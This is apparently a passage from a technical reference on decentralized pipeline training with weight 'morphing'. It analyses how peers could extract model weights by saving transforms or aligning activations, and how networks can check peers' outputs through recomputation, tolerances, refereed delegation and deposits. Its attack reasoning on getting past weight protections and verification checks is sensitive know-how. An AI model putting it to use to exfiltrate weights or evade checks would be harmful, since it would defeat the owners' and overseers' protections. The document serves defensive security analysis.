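The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, the smallest with 124 million weights. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, with a morphing step every half million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, the final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without morphing. Very slight stretching ($\varepsilon=0.01$) also did no harm, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the losses rose to between 3.66 and 4.48. Morphing added 1.6% to the training time when a transform was applied every 100 training steps. For training, only transforms that are orthogonal or very nearly so seem practical.

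In the experiment that matters most for the excludability ratio, the attacker had every stage, all from different times. Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as its own stage and stitched together copies of the layers that did not match at any boundary. They did this with Meta's published weights and with a version they had trained themselves. The stitched models began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Further training repaired them, but reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80% with orthogonal transforms and roughly 100% with stretching ones.

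So the weights in a mismatched collection are only slightly useful, at least to a thief who simply resumes training. From these figures, Long and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays above 0.6, far above their threshold of 0.1. There are two reasons to expect a lower ratio from a better attack.

Every boundary in the test was inconsistent, whereas a real stage usually has several layers that come from the same moment and still fit one another. A coalition might also get some neighbouring stages at the same time. Long and colleagues mention that a model with only a few inconsistent boundaries trains best at a smaller step size, close to the one for polishing a finished model, but they report compute figures only for models with many.

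The other is that the thief in the test didn't take advantage of the fact that a stolen finished model's layers are all intact and only the bridge matrices are missing. A thief who knew this could freeze the billion or so stolen weights and train just the 4.2 million numbers at each boundary. It's unclear whether this would work, since every boundary has to be roughly right before the loss provides much useful training signal. Long and colleagues don't report trying it.

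All of these experiments were simulations on a single machine. Long and colleagues say that the real delays will depend on the network, and that they did not study side channels such as timing, through which a machine can leak information without sending it.

### A peer who stays and saves copies

The security estimate assumes that peers delete each transform right after using it, but the peers are strangers who control their own machines. A peer can change the software to save every transform to disk without anyone else noticing. All replicas of a stage must apply the same $T$, so every peer on either side of the boundary sees it. A peer who holds stage 7 from March to June and logs the transforms has the bridge matrices for both of the stage's boundaries between any two dates in that period.

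The log isn't even necessary. The rest of this argument is this reference's own inference from the equations of Long and colleagues. In the toy example, a peer who has saved $V$ and $V(2)$ can compute

$$V^{-1}\,V(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the bridge matrix. The same works in a finished transformer, since two copies of a stage differ only by the transforms. The normalisation matrix $Q_n$ gives the clearest example. After $t$ steps it equals $[T(1)\cdots T(t)]^{-1}Q_n(0)$. The random starting matrix hides the transforms from anyone with a single copy, but between two copies it cancels:

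$$Q_n(t)\,Q_n(t')^{-1} = T(t+1)\cdots T(t').$$

Long and colleagues describe the starting matrix as fixed, so this should hold during training too, even though the other weights change.

A second copy of a stage from a different date tells a thief nothing new about the model by itself, but it lets the thief link neighbouring stages from the two dates. Suppose the thief held stages 6 and 7 in March, and stages 7 and 8 in June. The thief can use the two copies of stage 7 to compute the bridge matrix, which converts the activations between stages 6 and 7 from their March form to their June form. The thief can then run stage 6 from March, multiply its output by this matrix, and run stages 7 and 8 from June. Skip connections don't prevent this, because the thief uses each copy of a stage whole and converts only the activations between stages.

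The thief therefore needs to get both stages in each neighbouring pair at roughly the same time, though different pairs can come from different times. This is the condition for partial incompatibility. The three-step formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the thief knows only the latest transform. The weaker formula applies to a peer who saves copies, even in a transformer.

Suppose a thief with two machines attacks a finished model of 20 stages, and each arrival lands in a random stage. One machine waits in stage 1 while the other leaves and rejoins under new names until it lands in stage 2. Then the first machine leaves and rejoins until it lands in stage 3, and so on. Each stage takes 20 arrivals on average, so the whole model takes about 400. Without morphing, collecting all 20 stages takes about 72 arrivals. Morphing therefore multiplies this thief's work by between five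 and six, far less than the protection in the table. A thief with more machines would finish sooner, and a thief with only one could not use this method.

Long and colleagues propose three obstacles. Machines keep their stage once they have it, the network does not tell them which stage that is, and those that have waited longest get the next free place. They argue that an attacker would have to pull out all its machines at once and hope that two of them land next to each other within three steps. Their argument doesn't apply to the thief described here, who leaves one machine in place while the other tries again. Two machines can also tell that they are neighbours, since they receive the same transform. Keeping machines in the same stage even helps the thief, who can then save copies over a long period.

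The queue is a more serious obstacle. If many honest machines are waiting, each attempt takes a long time, and if few are waiting, the thief's machine may be given the same place it just left. At one arrival a day, 400 arrivals take about 13 months.

### Matching the activations

A thief might also recover a bridge matrix from the activations. Suppose the same text passes through a finished model at two different times. At any boundary, the activations are the same apart from the basis, so

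$$X(t') = X(t)\,\hat{T}.$$

Someone who has both sets of activations can solve for $\hat{T}$ if the text is long and varied enough. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that $k$ matched pairs in general position fix a rotation in $k$ dimensions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack would need 2,048 tokens, and the batches in the overhead test had 4,096. Long and colleagues concede that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

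Long and colleagues reply that the same input rarely comes up twice, because training data is vast and goes to pipelines at random, and customers ask different things. An attacker could force a match by running another machine earlier in the pipeline and feeding in the same made-up activations both times, but they argue that these activations would look different from honest ones, so the network would probably expel the attacker before the second attempt.

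That may be adequate during training, but it is less convincing once the model is for sale, because a thief can be a customer as well as a peer. By this reference's reasoning, the thief could submit the same query on two dates and wait for it to pass through the right machines, and the activations would be genuine. Some repetition would happen anyway, because many services put the same instructions in front of every query, and in the usual kind of language model the activations for an opening passage don't depend on what follows.

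The thief probably doesn't need identical inputs either. An orthogonal transform preserves every distance and angle, so the activations from two dates form clouds of points with the same shape, turned in different directions. If that shape is distinctive enough, the thief could work out the rotation from the clouds alone. Researchers have solved a similar problem for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates between the embeddings of two models without any matched pairs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes a simpler method that finds clusters in each cloud, matches them by their distances from one another, and refines the resulting rotation. With about 52,000 sentences, half for each model and none in common, it found the correct counterpart of a new sentence 96–100%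 of the time. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

Dar aligned two different models, whose geometry is only approximately the same. Stages taken from a UPM at two dates come from one model and differ by an exact rotation, so aligning them ought to be easier. However, activations inside a language model represent single tokens instead of whole sentences, and a thief would have to align every boundary correctly. Nobody appears to have tried this. If it worked, a thief would need only one copy of each stage from any date, with a sample of its activations, and morphing would add almost nothing to the 72 arrivals.

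Nobody outside Pluralis seems to have published an analysis of UPMs, so the best outside evidence comes from related schemes that hide users' text or cached data. Yukhimchuk and colleagues use a secret rotation to hide a user's text from the server that runs the model. They warn that lengths and distances remain visible, that reusing the same rotation may allow stronger attacks, and that the method is not cryptography. They also tried to recover the rotation by comparing the rotated weights with the public originals. These attacks became less successful as fine-tuning moved the hidden weights away from the originals, and ended up close to random guessing. Two copies of a stage in a finished UPM lack this protection because there is no such difference between them.

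*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) gives the general rule that a disguise is open to attack if it leaves some measurable property unchanged. Using a new disguise each time doesn't necessarily help. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that randomly reorders activations on each use. The attacker sends the same text repeatedly, puts the shuffled activations into a common order, and solves for the weights.

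Not all of these attacks work against UPMs. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) breaks a scheme for protecting cached data, but its method relies on the restricted form of that scheme's transforms. UPMs use general rotations, which a single known pair of vectors would not reveal.

### The checks that morphing depends on

Long and colleagues' scheme requires, as a standard condition, that the network already have some way to ensure that every participant sends valid activations. They don't supply one, but their defense against forged activations depends on it. The network is to compare each machine's output with the same stage's earlier output and with the current output of the stage's other replicas. If this check misses the forgery, an attacker can feed in the same forged activations on two dates and solve for the bridge matrix.

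Replicas of a stage share a basis at any given moment, so their outputs are easy to compare. Comparing a stage's output with earlier output is harder because the coordinates change every 30 seconds, and any statistical check, such as the one by Dolatabadi and colleagues, has to allow for that. An attacker who can send false results undetected may also be able to get the weights, so a network that adopts UPMs can't wait until the weights are safe to address false results.

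## What a check of a stage's output needs to know

With or without morphing, a check for false results in the forward pass of stage $i$ tests only whether the activations $X_i$ are the output of that stage, with its weights $\theta_i$, on the input $X_{i-1}$.

The claim can be true even when the result is worthless. If 1B sends garbage and 2A processes it correctly, 2A passes. If 2A's owner resubmits an input and output from an earlier batch and the weights haven't changed, 2A passes again unless somebody compares the reported input with what 1B sent. A peer who has replaced stage 2 with a smaller network can also do the arithmetic correctly with the wrong weights. A full check therefore has to establish which input and weights were used, as well as whether the calculation was correct. Networks can use hashes to do this. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it is infeasible to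 find two files with the same hash. If 2A publishes the hash of its weights before a batch arrives, its owner can't later produce different weights to fit a false answer.

### Activations, gradients and updates

To check activations, a verifier needs the stage's input, its weights at that moment, and any random numbers it drew. (Some training methods switch off parts of a layer at random.)

Activation gradients take more. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $X_i$, the stage has to return

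$$g_{i-1} = \left(\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial X_{i-1}}\right)^{\top} g_i.$$

The derivative depends on both the input and the weights, so the verifier has to run the forward pass first. It also needs $g_i$, which came from the next stage.

A weight update combines many batches. To repeat an update, the verifier needs the old weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step size, everything the machine received since its last update, and any weights it averaged with other replicas. At the message size of the Pluralis model, an update based on 100 texts involves 200 incoming messages, or about 17 gigabytes before compression and 170 megabytes after (this reference's calculation).

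The order of the data matters too, because adding the same gradients in a different order can change the result slightly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-weight model from the company Gensyn, built so that anyone can repeat any step of its training. A seed and a list of the source files fix the sequence of training text, so an auditor can rebuild every batch. The seed and list wouldn't be enough for a stage in the middle of an Agora pipeline, because its input is activations and the batch it gets depends on which machine was least busy at the time. By this reference's reasoning, the machines would have to keep a log.

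A peer can do one of these jobs honestly and fake another. The owner of 2A could update the stage 2 weights correctly and still send nonsense to 3C, and a check of the weights alone would miss it.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What the verifier must hold | What a cheat can still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | The stage's weights, its input, any random numbers, and software that gives identical results on different machines. For updates, also the optimizer's running averages and all the messages in order | Nothing on the steps the verifier repeats, anything on the others |
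| Recomputation within a tolerance | The same data without the special software, plus a limit on honest error | Errors below the limit |
| Statistical plausibility | A summary of what honest outputs look like, but no weights | False outputs that resemble honest ones |
| Proof | The proof, a hash of the weights, and the input and output or their hashes | Nothing, unless the cheat can break the cryptography |

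We assume in every row that the input and the weights are the right ones. Recomputation is the simplest of the four methods. SENTINEL, from Dolatabadi and colleagues, tests whether a stage's output is statistically plausible. Zero-knowledge proofs let a machine prove a result without revealing its weights.

### Why two honest machines disagree

When Long described the verification problem in December 2024, one obstacle was that the same layer run on the same data gives slightly different outputs from run to run. A check that requires two outputs to be identical would therefore wrongly flag honest peers as cheating.

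The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 at each step and rounds it to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Both answers follow the rules of the arithmetic. Real machines keep more digits, about seven in the 32-bit format, but a matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products for every number it produces.

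A graphics card (GPU) splits each of these sums among many threads and then combines the partial sums. How it does so depends on the card's design, as *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains. Software can also make the same card give different results for the same inputs. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs often choose between several versions of an operation by timing them, and that some versions add numbers in whatever order the threads finish.

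Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of hardware.

The differences are usually tiny. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran three models on four types of Nvidia GPU in 32-bit arithmetic. The results typically differed by between one part in a million and one part in 100,000, and the differences did not grow steadily from layer to layer. Lower-precision number formats are more sensitive. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, the predicted token changed 18 times as often in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

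### Making the results identical

One remedy is to fix the order of every sum. In a matrix product, each output number is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k} A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

The outputs don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many at once in any order. Only the sum over $k$ has to run in a fixed sequence. Arun and colleagues built the RepOps library on this principle. Training a language model of about a billion weights with RepOps took 67% longer on a datacenter GPU and 374% longer on an older card with less memory. This version handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

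Donaghy and colleagues extended the library to a cluster of 48 GPUs and trained their model on 400 billion tokens. An auditor can repeat any training step on one Nvidia GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, not counting the time spent hashing the weights. To limit the slowdown, they used 8-bit integers, and the loss drifted about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

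A fixed order isn't enough for the newest 4-bit formats, because different manufacturers' chips round the intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid that rounding. In the earlier example, a machine with four digits would get 100.8 in either order, because nothing would need rounding until the end. Products of 4-bit numbers are so short that adding them usually needs no intermediate rounding either. In their test, 99.2% of the matrix outputs needed no more than the 24 binary digits available. Their method uses a quick bound to find outputs that are certain to be exact and computes the rest with slower, exact routines. An 8-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps came out identical to the last bit on AMD and Nvidia hardware. Each step took 12–60% longer for larger inputs and up to 77% longer for smaller ones.

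Large developers also want repeatable results, at least for finding bugs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the software behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 makes training deterministic end to end. This is a weaker property than a network of strangers needs, because a computation can repeat exactly on one company's hardware and still give a different result on someone else's.

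Exact recomputation looked out of reach in 2024 but is now possible, with an overhead somewhere between 12% and several times the normal computation. Nobody seems to have used it yet in a pipeline of mixed home machines. In Agora, replicas' weights also differ slightly between averaging rounds, so even with perfect arithmetic, 2B would need 2A's copy of stage 2 to reproduce 2A's output exactly.

### What a tolerance lets through

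The cheaper course is to accept any answer close enough to the verifier's own:

$$|X_i - X_i'| \le \tau,$$

where $X_i'$ is the verifier's result and $\tau$ the largest difference that honest machines should produce. A cheat can then add any error smaller than $\tau$. Someone who sends random numbers to save electricity will fail, but someone who does all the work and wants to steer the model may have room to do it.

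Yao and colleagues measured how much room a check's error limits leave an attacker. Their system checks each operation inside a model separately. Their simulated attacker adds a small error to the result of each operation, chosen to change the model's final prediction while staying within every limit.

The researchers tested two kinds of limit. The first is derived from theory and covers the worst possible rounding. Under the strictest version of that worst case, attacks succeeded 6–13% of the time on an 8-billion-weight language model and up to 59% of the time on an older, smaller one. A version that allows for rounding errors partly cancelling out cut these rates to at most 2.4% and zero, respectively. The second kind of limit is based on measured differences between real GPUs and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. No attack succeeded under it, even after the researchers tripled the limit,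 and the system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model.

These results are encouraging, but they concern single predictions by finished models. An attacker in a training run could push in the same direction for thousands of steps, and the experiments don't rule out that the effect would add up. The tight limits also depend on near-identical conditions. If a replica in Agora checks another with its own copy of the weights, $\tau$ has to cover the difference between the copies as well as the rounding, which leaves a cheat more room. (Both points are this reference's inference.)

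### Giving every machine its neighbour's work

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal for pipelines in which each stage repeats the previous stage's computation. Every machine holds its own layers and a copy of the previous stage's layers. In the earlier example, 2A sends 3C both its input and its output. 3C runs its copy of stage 2 on the input and compares the result with 2A's output before starting its own work.

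2A could get around this by sending a made-up input with the correct output for that input. A direct link from 1B to 3C prevents that, because 3C also receives what 1B actually sent. The backward pass works the same way in reverse. An alarm from 3C could mean that 1B, 2A or 3C itself is lying. If a trusted central server relays the messages, only two suspects remain, and the pipeline can skip both of their stages for that batch.

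Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning existing models of up to 7 billion weights while an attacker flipped the signs of a stage's activations in half of the training iterations. On scientific abstracts, the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-weight model was 35 without an attack, 185 under attack, and 19 under attack with the defence. The defence shouldn't have made the model better than it was without an attack, and the researchers suspect that skipping stages happened to reduce overfitting. The experiment therefore shows that the defence stops crude attacks but gives little evidence of how it affects ordinary training. The researchers also assumed that the first and last stages were honest.

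Dolatabadi and colleagues object that duplication uses half of a network's resources for checking. Duplication also requires 3C to hold the current weights of two stages and to receive every update to stage 2 while it checks that stage.

### Random rechecks and deposits

If checking everything takes too much computation, a network can check a sample. Long proposed this fallback in 2024, with occasional recalculation, a tolerance for small differences, and a deposit at stake. The checkers might be replicas or dedicated validators, like those in the training network IOTA.

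The size of the deposit follows from a short calculation, which is this reference's own. Let $r$ be the payment for a batch, $c$ the cost of doing the work, $q$ the chance of a check and $D$ the deposit. An honest peer earns $r-c$ per batch. A peer who fakes the work earns $r$ if nobody checks and loses $D$ if somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$(1-q)\,r - qD \le r - c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\,(r + D) \ge c.$$

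If the work costs 80% of the payment and the network checks 1% of batches, the deposit must be at least 79 payments. If each check misses half of the fakes, the minimum rises to 159. The peer also must not know which batches the network will check until after sending its results.

Long admits that contributors then have to lock up money as well as supply hardware. Checkers also need a motive to do their work, because when cheating is rare they can save effort by approving everything without looking at it. Long mentions "jackpots" as a way to keep them working.

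A deposit doesn't deter someone who is willing to lose it. If 1% of batches are checked, a saboteur has an even chance of sending 69 false ones before the first check (this reference's calculation). Dolatabadi and colleagues rule out random sampling because some of the attacks they tested do their damage within a few iterations.

To check a stage's output later, a verifier also needs a copy of the weights from when the stage produced it. If the network uses morphing, that copy must be in the basis the stage was using at the time. A verifier with last week's copy of stage 2 can't check today's activations without the bridge matrix, even if training has finished and nothing else has changed.

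### Replaying from saved checkpoints

A verifier can also wait until a peer has done a long stretch of training and then check parts of it. This is the idea behind proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed for settling who trained a model and for checking work done by others. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which data went into each step, along with signatures of the data and the training settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps, and accepts the result if

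$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $W'_{t+k}$ are the weights the verifier obtains, $W_{t+k}$ the recorded ones, $d$ a measure of distance and $\delta$ the tolerance.

Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier checks only the few largest changes in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to move in small steps, and Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain sudden jumps.

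Several of the same researchers later attacked the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that a trainer who knows how the verifier picks its samples can make the honest updates large and hide false ones among the small ones. The tolerance is also a weak point because nobody knows exactly how much noise honest training produces. An earlier attack relied on a setting that allowed the weights to be 10% off after 100 steps. Checking shorter stretches with a smaller tolerance defeated that attack, but Fang and colleagues devised others that needed less computation and worked under other settings.

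They also found that scaling the tolerance with the size of the update keeps a false update from pointing in a very different direction from the true one. This repair stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop all attacks. A proof would require answers to open questions about how neural networks learn.

*Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the replay. The trainer embeds a chain of watermarks in the model during training, and the verifier looks for them, which takes 1.5–10% of the work of checking an ordinary proof-of-learning. Deng also adapted the method to models split among different participants. The watermarks are evidence that a training process took place, but it appears they wouldn't show whether a given set of activations was correct.

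A checkpoint of stage 2 contains only weights, not the messages 2A sent to 3C, and 3C has used those messages long before anyone examines the checkpoint. This is the main difficulty with all records of this kind in a pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checkpoint-based checks ineffective against the attacks they study. To be useful here, the record would also need hashes of the messages, and 3C would have to confirm that it received the same numbers that 2A recorded.

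### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

In refereed delegation, two parties do the same computation, and the network accepts the result if their answers agree. If they disagree, a referee needs to redo only the first step where their calculations diverged. One honest party is enough, whereas a majority vote requires most of them to be honest. If every party is dishonest, the referee may accept a wrong answer. A peer that secretly runs both machines can also submit matching wrong answers, so that no dispute reaches the referee.

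Arun and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Suppose two trainers disagree about the result of 8,000 training steps, and each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. Each sends the referee hashes of its 20 checkpoints. The first pair of hashes that differ identifies which 400 steps contain the error. Both trainers rerun those steps, saving a checkpoint every 20, and the referee compares the hashes again. They then rerun the 20 steps before the first mismatch, saving a checkpoint after every step. After this third round, the referee has found the first step on which they disagree. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run.

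Next, the referee looks inside that step. Software can break a training step down into a fixed list of operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. For each one, the trainer records what the operation is, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first phase is itself built from these records, so a trainer can't change the story halfway through. The referee finds the first record on which the two trainers differ, and there are three possibilities:

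- They name different operations or connections. The referee compares both with the agreed design of the model.
- They give different hashes for an input. If the input is a weight, the honest trainer can supply a short proof that it belongs to the agreed starting checkpoint. If it came from an earlier operation, the referee looks up the output that both trainers already accepted.
- They agree on the inputs but not on the output. Only now does the referee need actual numbers. A trainer sends the inputs of that one operation, and the referee recomputes it.

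So the referee sees the model's design, a list of hashes and, at most, one operation's operands. It never needs a whole stage. In a model with 5,120 numbers per token, like the one Pluralis trained, a square weight matrix has about 26 million entries, or 4% of one of 13 equal stages. The referee could ask for still less, because Arun and colleagues note that operations can be broken into smaller ones. A single disputed number in a matrix product depends on one row of activations and one column of weights, which here come to about 41 kilobytes. (These figures are this reference's calculations.)

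Arun and colleagues assume that the referee has the model's initial weights and the training data. That would be a serious problem for a network meant to keep its weights from being extracted. But the assumption looks stronger than necessary, since the steps above use only a hash of the starting checkpoint. For a dispute over one batch between 2A and 2B, the referee should need only a hash of the stage 2 weights and a hash of the activations that 1B sent.

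The method requires honest parties to get identical bits, so it adds the overhead of software like RepOps to that of doing the work twice. It also requires 2A and 2B to start from identical weights. Yao and colleagues drop the requirement for identical bits. In their system, one machine posts an answer with a deposit, and anyone may rerun the model and challenge the answer within a set time. The two sides then split the calculation into ever smaller parts, each time continuing with the first part whose results differ by more than the measured limit. When one operation remains, a referee tests it against the theoretical worst case. If that doesn't settle the dispute, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes, which works only if most of its members are honest. The extra work for the machine that posts the answer slowed an 8-billion-weight model by 0.3%.

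Yao and colleagues designed this for models whose weights are public, so they can let any challenger run the whole model. In a pipeline with private weights, the referee and the committee could still work with one operation at a time, but the challenger would need all of stage 2's weights, because nobody can tell that 2A's output is false without running the whole stage.

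## Does recomputation by others expose the model?

If nobody can catch a false output from 2A without stage 2's weights, a network seems to have to choose between honest work and a model that nobody can steal. The argument, in this reference's own wording, has four steps:

1. A sound check redoes the work.
2. Redoing a stage's work requires that stage's weights.
3. Each further holder of those weights makes the model easier to extract.
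4. So the better a network checks its peers, the weaker its non-extractability.

The conclusion doesn't follow in the most ordinary case, where the checker is a replica that already holds the weights, even though each premise sounds plausible. It does follow for some other designs, where its importance depends mainly on how large a coalition the network must withstand.

### Who has to run the stage

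Recomputation by definition means repeating the computation, but a cryptographic proof can be just as sound without repeating anything. Refereed delegation partly avoids the repetition. Somebody still has to run the whole stage to notice an error, but the referee repeats only one operation, which Arun and colleagues say takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

A referee sees a little more of the model with each dispute. In a model the size of the one Pluralis trained, a dispute could come down to one column of 5,120 weights. If every dispute did, the referee would need about 129,000 of them, all over different columns, to see one of 13 equal stages (this reference's calculation). Two dishonest replicas could stage those disputes to leak the weights, but they already have the weights and could hand them over without any dispute.

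The second premise is true of whoever runs the full stage, unless special hardware or encryption hides the weights from the machine's owner. But it doesn't require the checker to be someone new, so the third premise depends on which checks give a stage's weights to a party that didn't already have them.

### Which checks add a holder

To rerun a batch that 2A has processed, 2B needs 2A's input and output. 2B already has the stage 2 weights, so the check doesn't give them to anyone new, and the thief's chances of extracting the model don't change.

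In a comparison by Dolatabadi and colleagues, full duplication halves throughput, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483. Rechecking a random 5% of batches would reduce it by only about 5%. To check everything without losing speed, a network has to double the number of replicas, which adds new holders of the weights.

**Replicas added for checking.** Each extra replica is one more position a thief's machine might be assigned, so the third premise is plainly true here, though the effect can be too small to matter. In a network with 32 stages and morphing, going from five replicas to six multiplies a 1% coalition's chance of extraction over a million morphing steps by about 200, from roughly 5 in $10^{22}$ to 1 in $10^{19}$ (this reference's calculation, from the formula of Long and colleagues).

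The extra holder might also be the network's owner. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend that the owner keep at least one trusted machine in every stage, so that training can continue if the volunteers drop out. Their example has 40 stages and eight replicas, with the owner running 40 of the 320 machines. If those 40 only checked, they could repeat about one in seven of the volunteers' batches. No volunteer would gain any weights from this, but the owner would hold the entire model, so the arrangement protects the model only from the volunteers.

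**Using one verifier for several stages** is much worse, and a real network has done it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which dedicated validators check the contributors, called miners. At intervals, all the miners in a stage share their full weights and optimizer averages. A validator picks a miner at random, copies its state, reruns part of its training and compares the activations. The miners don't know when a validator is watching. To cover as many miners as possible, the first version uses the shortest monitoring period the design allows.

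Short periods help catch cheats, but each new period can also give the validator another stage. With 32 stages of equal size, a validator that picks miners at random needs about 130 periods on average to collect all 32 (this reference's calculation). If a period lasted an hour, that would take five and a half days. The validator wouldn't need false names or a place in the queue, because it is given the stages in order to check them. The early copies will be out of date by the time the last one arrives if the model is still learning quickly, but not if training is nearly finished.

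The obvious fix is to tie each verifier to one stage. The network then needs 32 verifiers with different owners, because a company that ran all 32 would have the whole model. Each verifier also gives a thief one more replica to steal from.

Recomputation by others does expose the model in the pipeline design of Lu and colleagues, where every machine holds its neighbour's stage as well as its own. A peer who saves copies can get past morphing by collecting pairs of neighbouring stages, which normally takes a second machine. In this design, a thief with one graphics card receives a pair each time they join. After joining about 130 times under new names, the thief would have the whole of a finished 32-stage model (this reference's inference).

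**Old snapshots.** Machines that may have to defend their work later need to keep the weights they used. Each machine keeps copies of its own stage, so at first nobody new holds any weights. But the copies stay on disk, even on honest peers' machines, and a thief can try to buy or steal them long after the batch is finished. Morphing makes this problem worse, as the last part of this section explains.

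Recomputation can also protect the weights. A thief may try to recover a bridge matrix by sending the same forged activations on two dates. Long and colleagues rely on the forged activations looking unusual. A replica that reruns the batch catches them even if they look normal, because they are the wrong output for the input.

Random rechecks give only modest protection for a single boundary. If the network repeats 5% of batches, a thief who needs one forged batch on each of two dates has a 90% chance that neither is repeated. Doing this separately at all 31 boundaries of a 32-stage model takes 62 forged batches, and the chance that none is repeated is about 4%. These figures are this reference's own, and a thief with machines in several consecutive stages could use one forgery for more than one boundary. In this case, the opposite of the fourth step holds, and checking more batches makes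 the model harder to steal.

### More replicas for honest votes, fewer against theft

If two replicas disagree on a sampled batch, the network has every replica of that stage run it and accepts the majority's answer. A coalition that controls most of the replicas in a stage wins every vote there and may get honest machines expelled.

If the coalition controls a share $p$ of the machines and the network assigns places at random, the chance that it has a majority among $R$ replicas, for odd $R$, is

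$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(R+1)/2}^{R} \binom{R}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{R-k}.$$

With $S$ stages, the chance that at least one has a dishonest majority is about $S \cdot P_{\text{maj}}$ when that product is small. This chance falls quickly as $R$ rises for any coalition well short of half the network.

However, adding replicas makes extraction more likely. With morphing, the chance of collecting a matching set over $T$ steps is roughly $(T-2)(3pR)^S$ when $3pR$ is small, so with 32 stages it grows as the 32nd power of the number of replicas. This is why Long and colleagues want $3pR$ below about 0.2.

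Take 32 stages and a million morphing steps, which is about a year at one every 30 seconds. A coalition with 1% of the machines faces five replicas per stage. The chance that it has a majority in a given stage is

$$10\,(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5\,(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about 3 in 10,000 for all 32 stages together. For extraction, the chance of getting a given stage within three steps is $1-0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$. Raised to the 32nd power and multiplied by a million, this gives about 5 in $10^{22}$. Both risks are small, so five replicas suit this network well.

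The table repeats the calculation for larger coalitions. Each row uses the smallest odd number of replicas that limits the chance of a dishonest majority to at most 4 in 10,000. All figures were calculated for this reference, and the extraction column uses the full formula instead of the approximation.

| Coalition's share of machines | Replicas needed | Chance of a dishonest majority in some stage, per assignment | Chance of extraction in a million steps |
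|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.2 in 10,000 | About 5 in $10^{22}$ |
| 2% | 7 | 1.7 in 10,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 3% | 9 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 4% | 9 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 5% | 11 | 1.9 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 10% | 17 | 3.7 in 10,000 | Practically certain |

Against a coalition below about 3%, a network can have both honest votes and a model that is hard to extract. Against a 1% coalition, the extraction risk stays under 1% with up to 27 replicas. The $3pR$ rule would allow only six, so it is very cautious for a pipeline this long. Above about 3%, no number of replicas meets both targets. Doubling the replicas to make up for full duplication also becomes dangerous at about 3%, where going from nine replicas to 18 raises the chance of extraction from 0.9% to near certainty.

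The last row is outside the range for which Long and colleagues intend their scheme, in which attackers hold 0.001% to 1% of the machines. At 10%, even a single replica per stage gives a $3pR$ of 0.3. But 10% is not unusually high for this field. Dolatabadi and colleagues, from the same company, test their own defence with 25% to 37.5% of the machines malicious.

### How often the network redraws places

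The two columns of probabilities in the table cover different periods. The chance of a dishonest majority applies to one assignment of machines to stages, whereas the extraction formula assumes a new assignment at every morphing step. If a network reassigned every machine every 30 seconds, the 1% coalition would hold a majority in some stage about 315 times a year.

No network would work like that. The joining rules allow a thief far fewer attempts than the formula assumes, so the extraction figures for 4% and above are too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the network redraws all the places once a day and that the thief has to hold every stage on the same day. By this reference's calculation:

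- A 1% coalition facing five replicas has an 11% chance of a majority in some stage at some point in the year. Seven replicas reduce this to 0.4%, and extraction remains out of reach.
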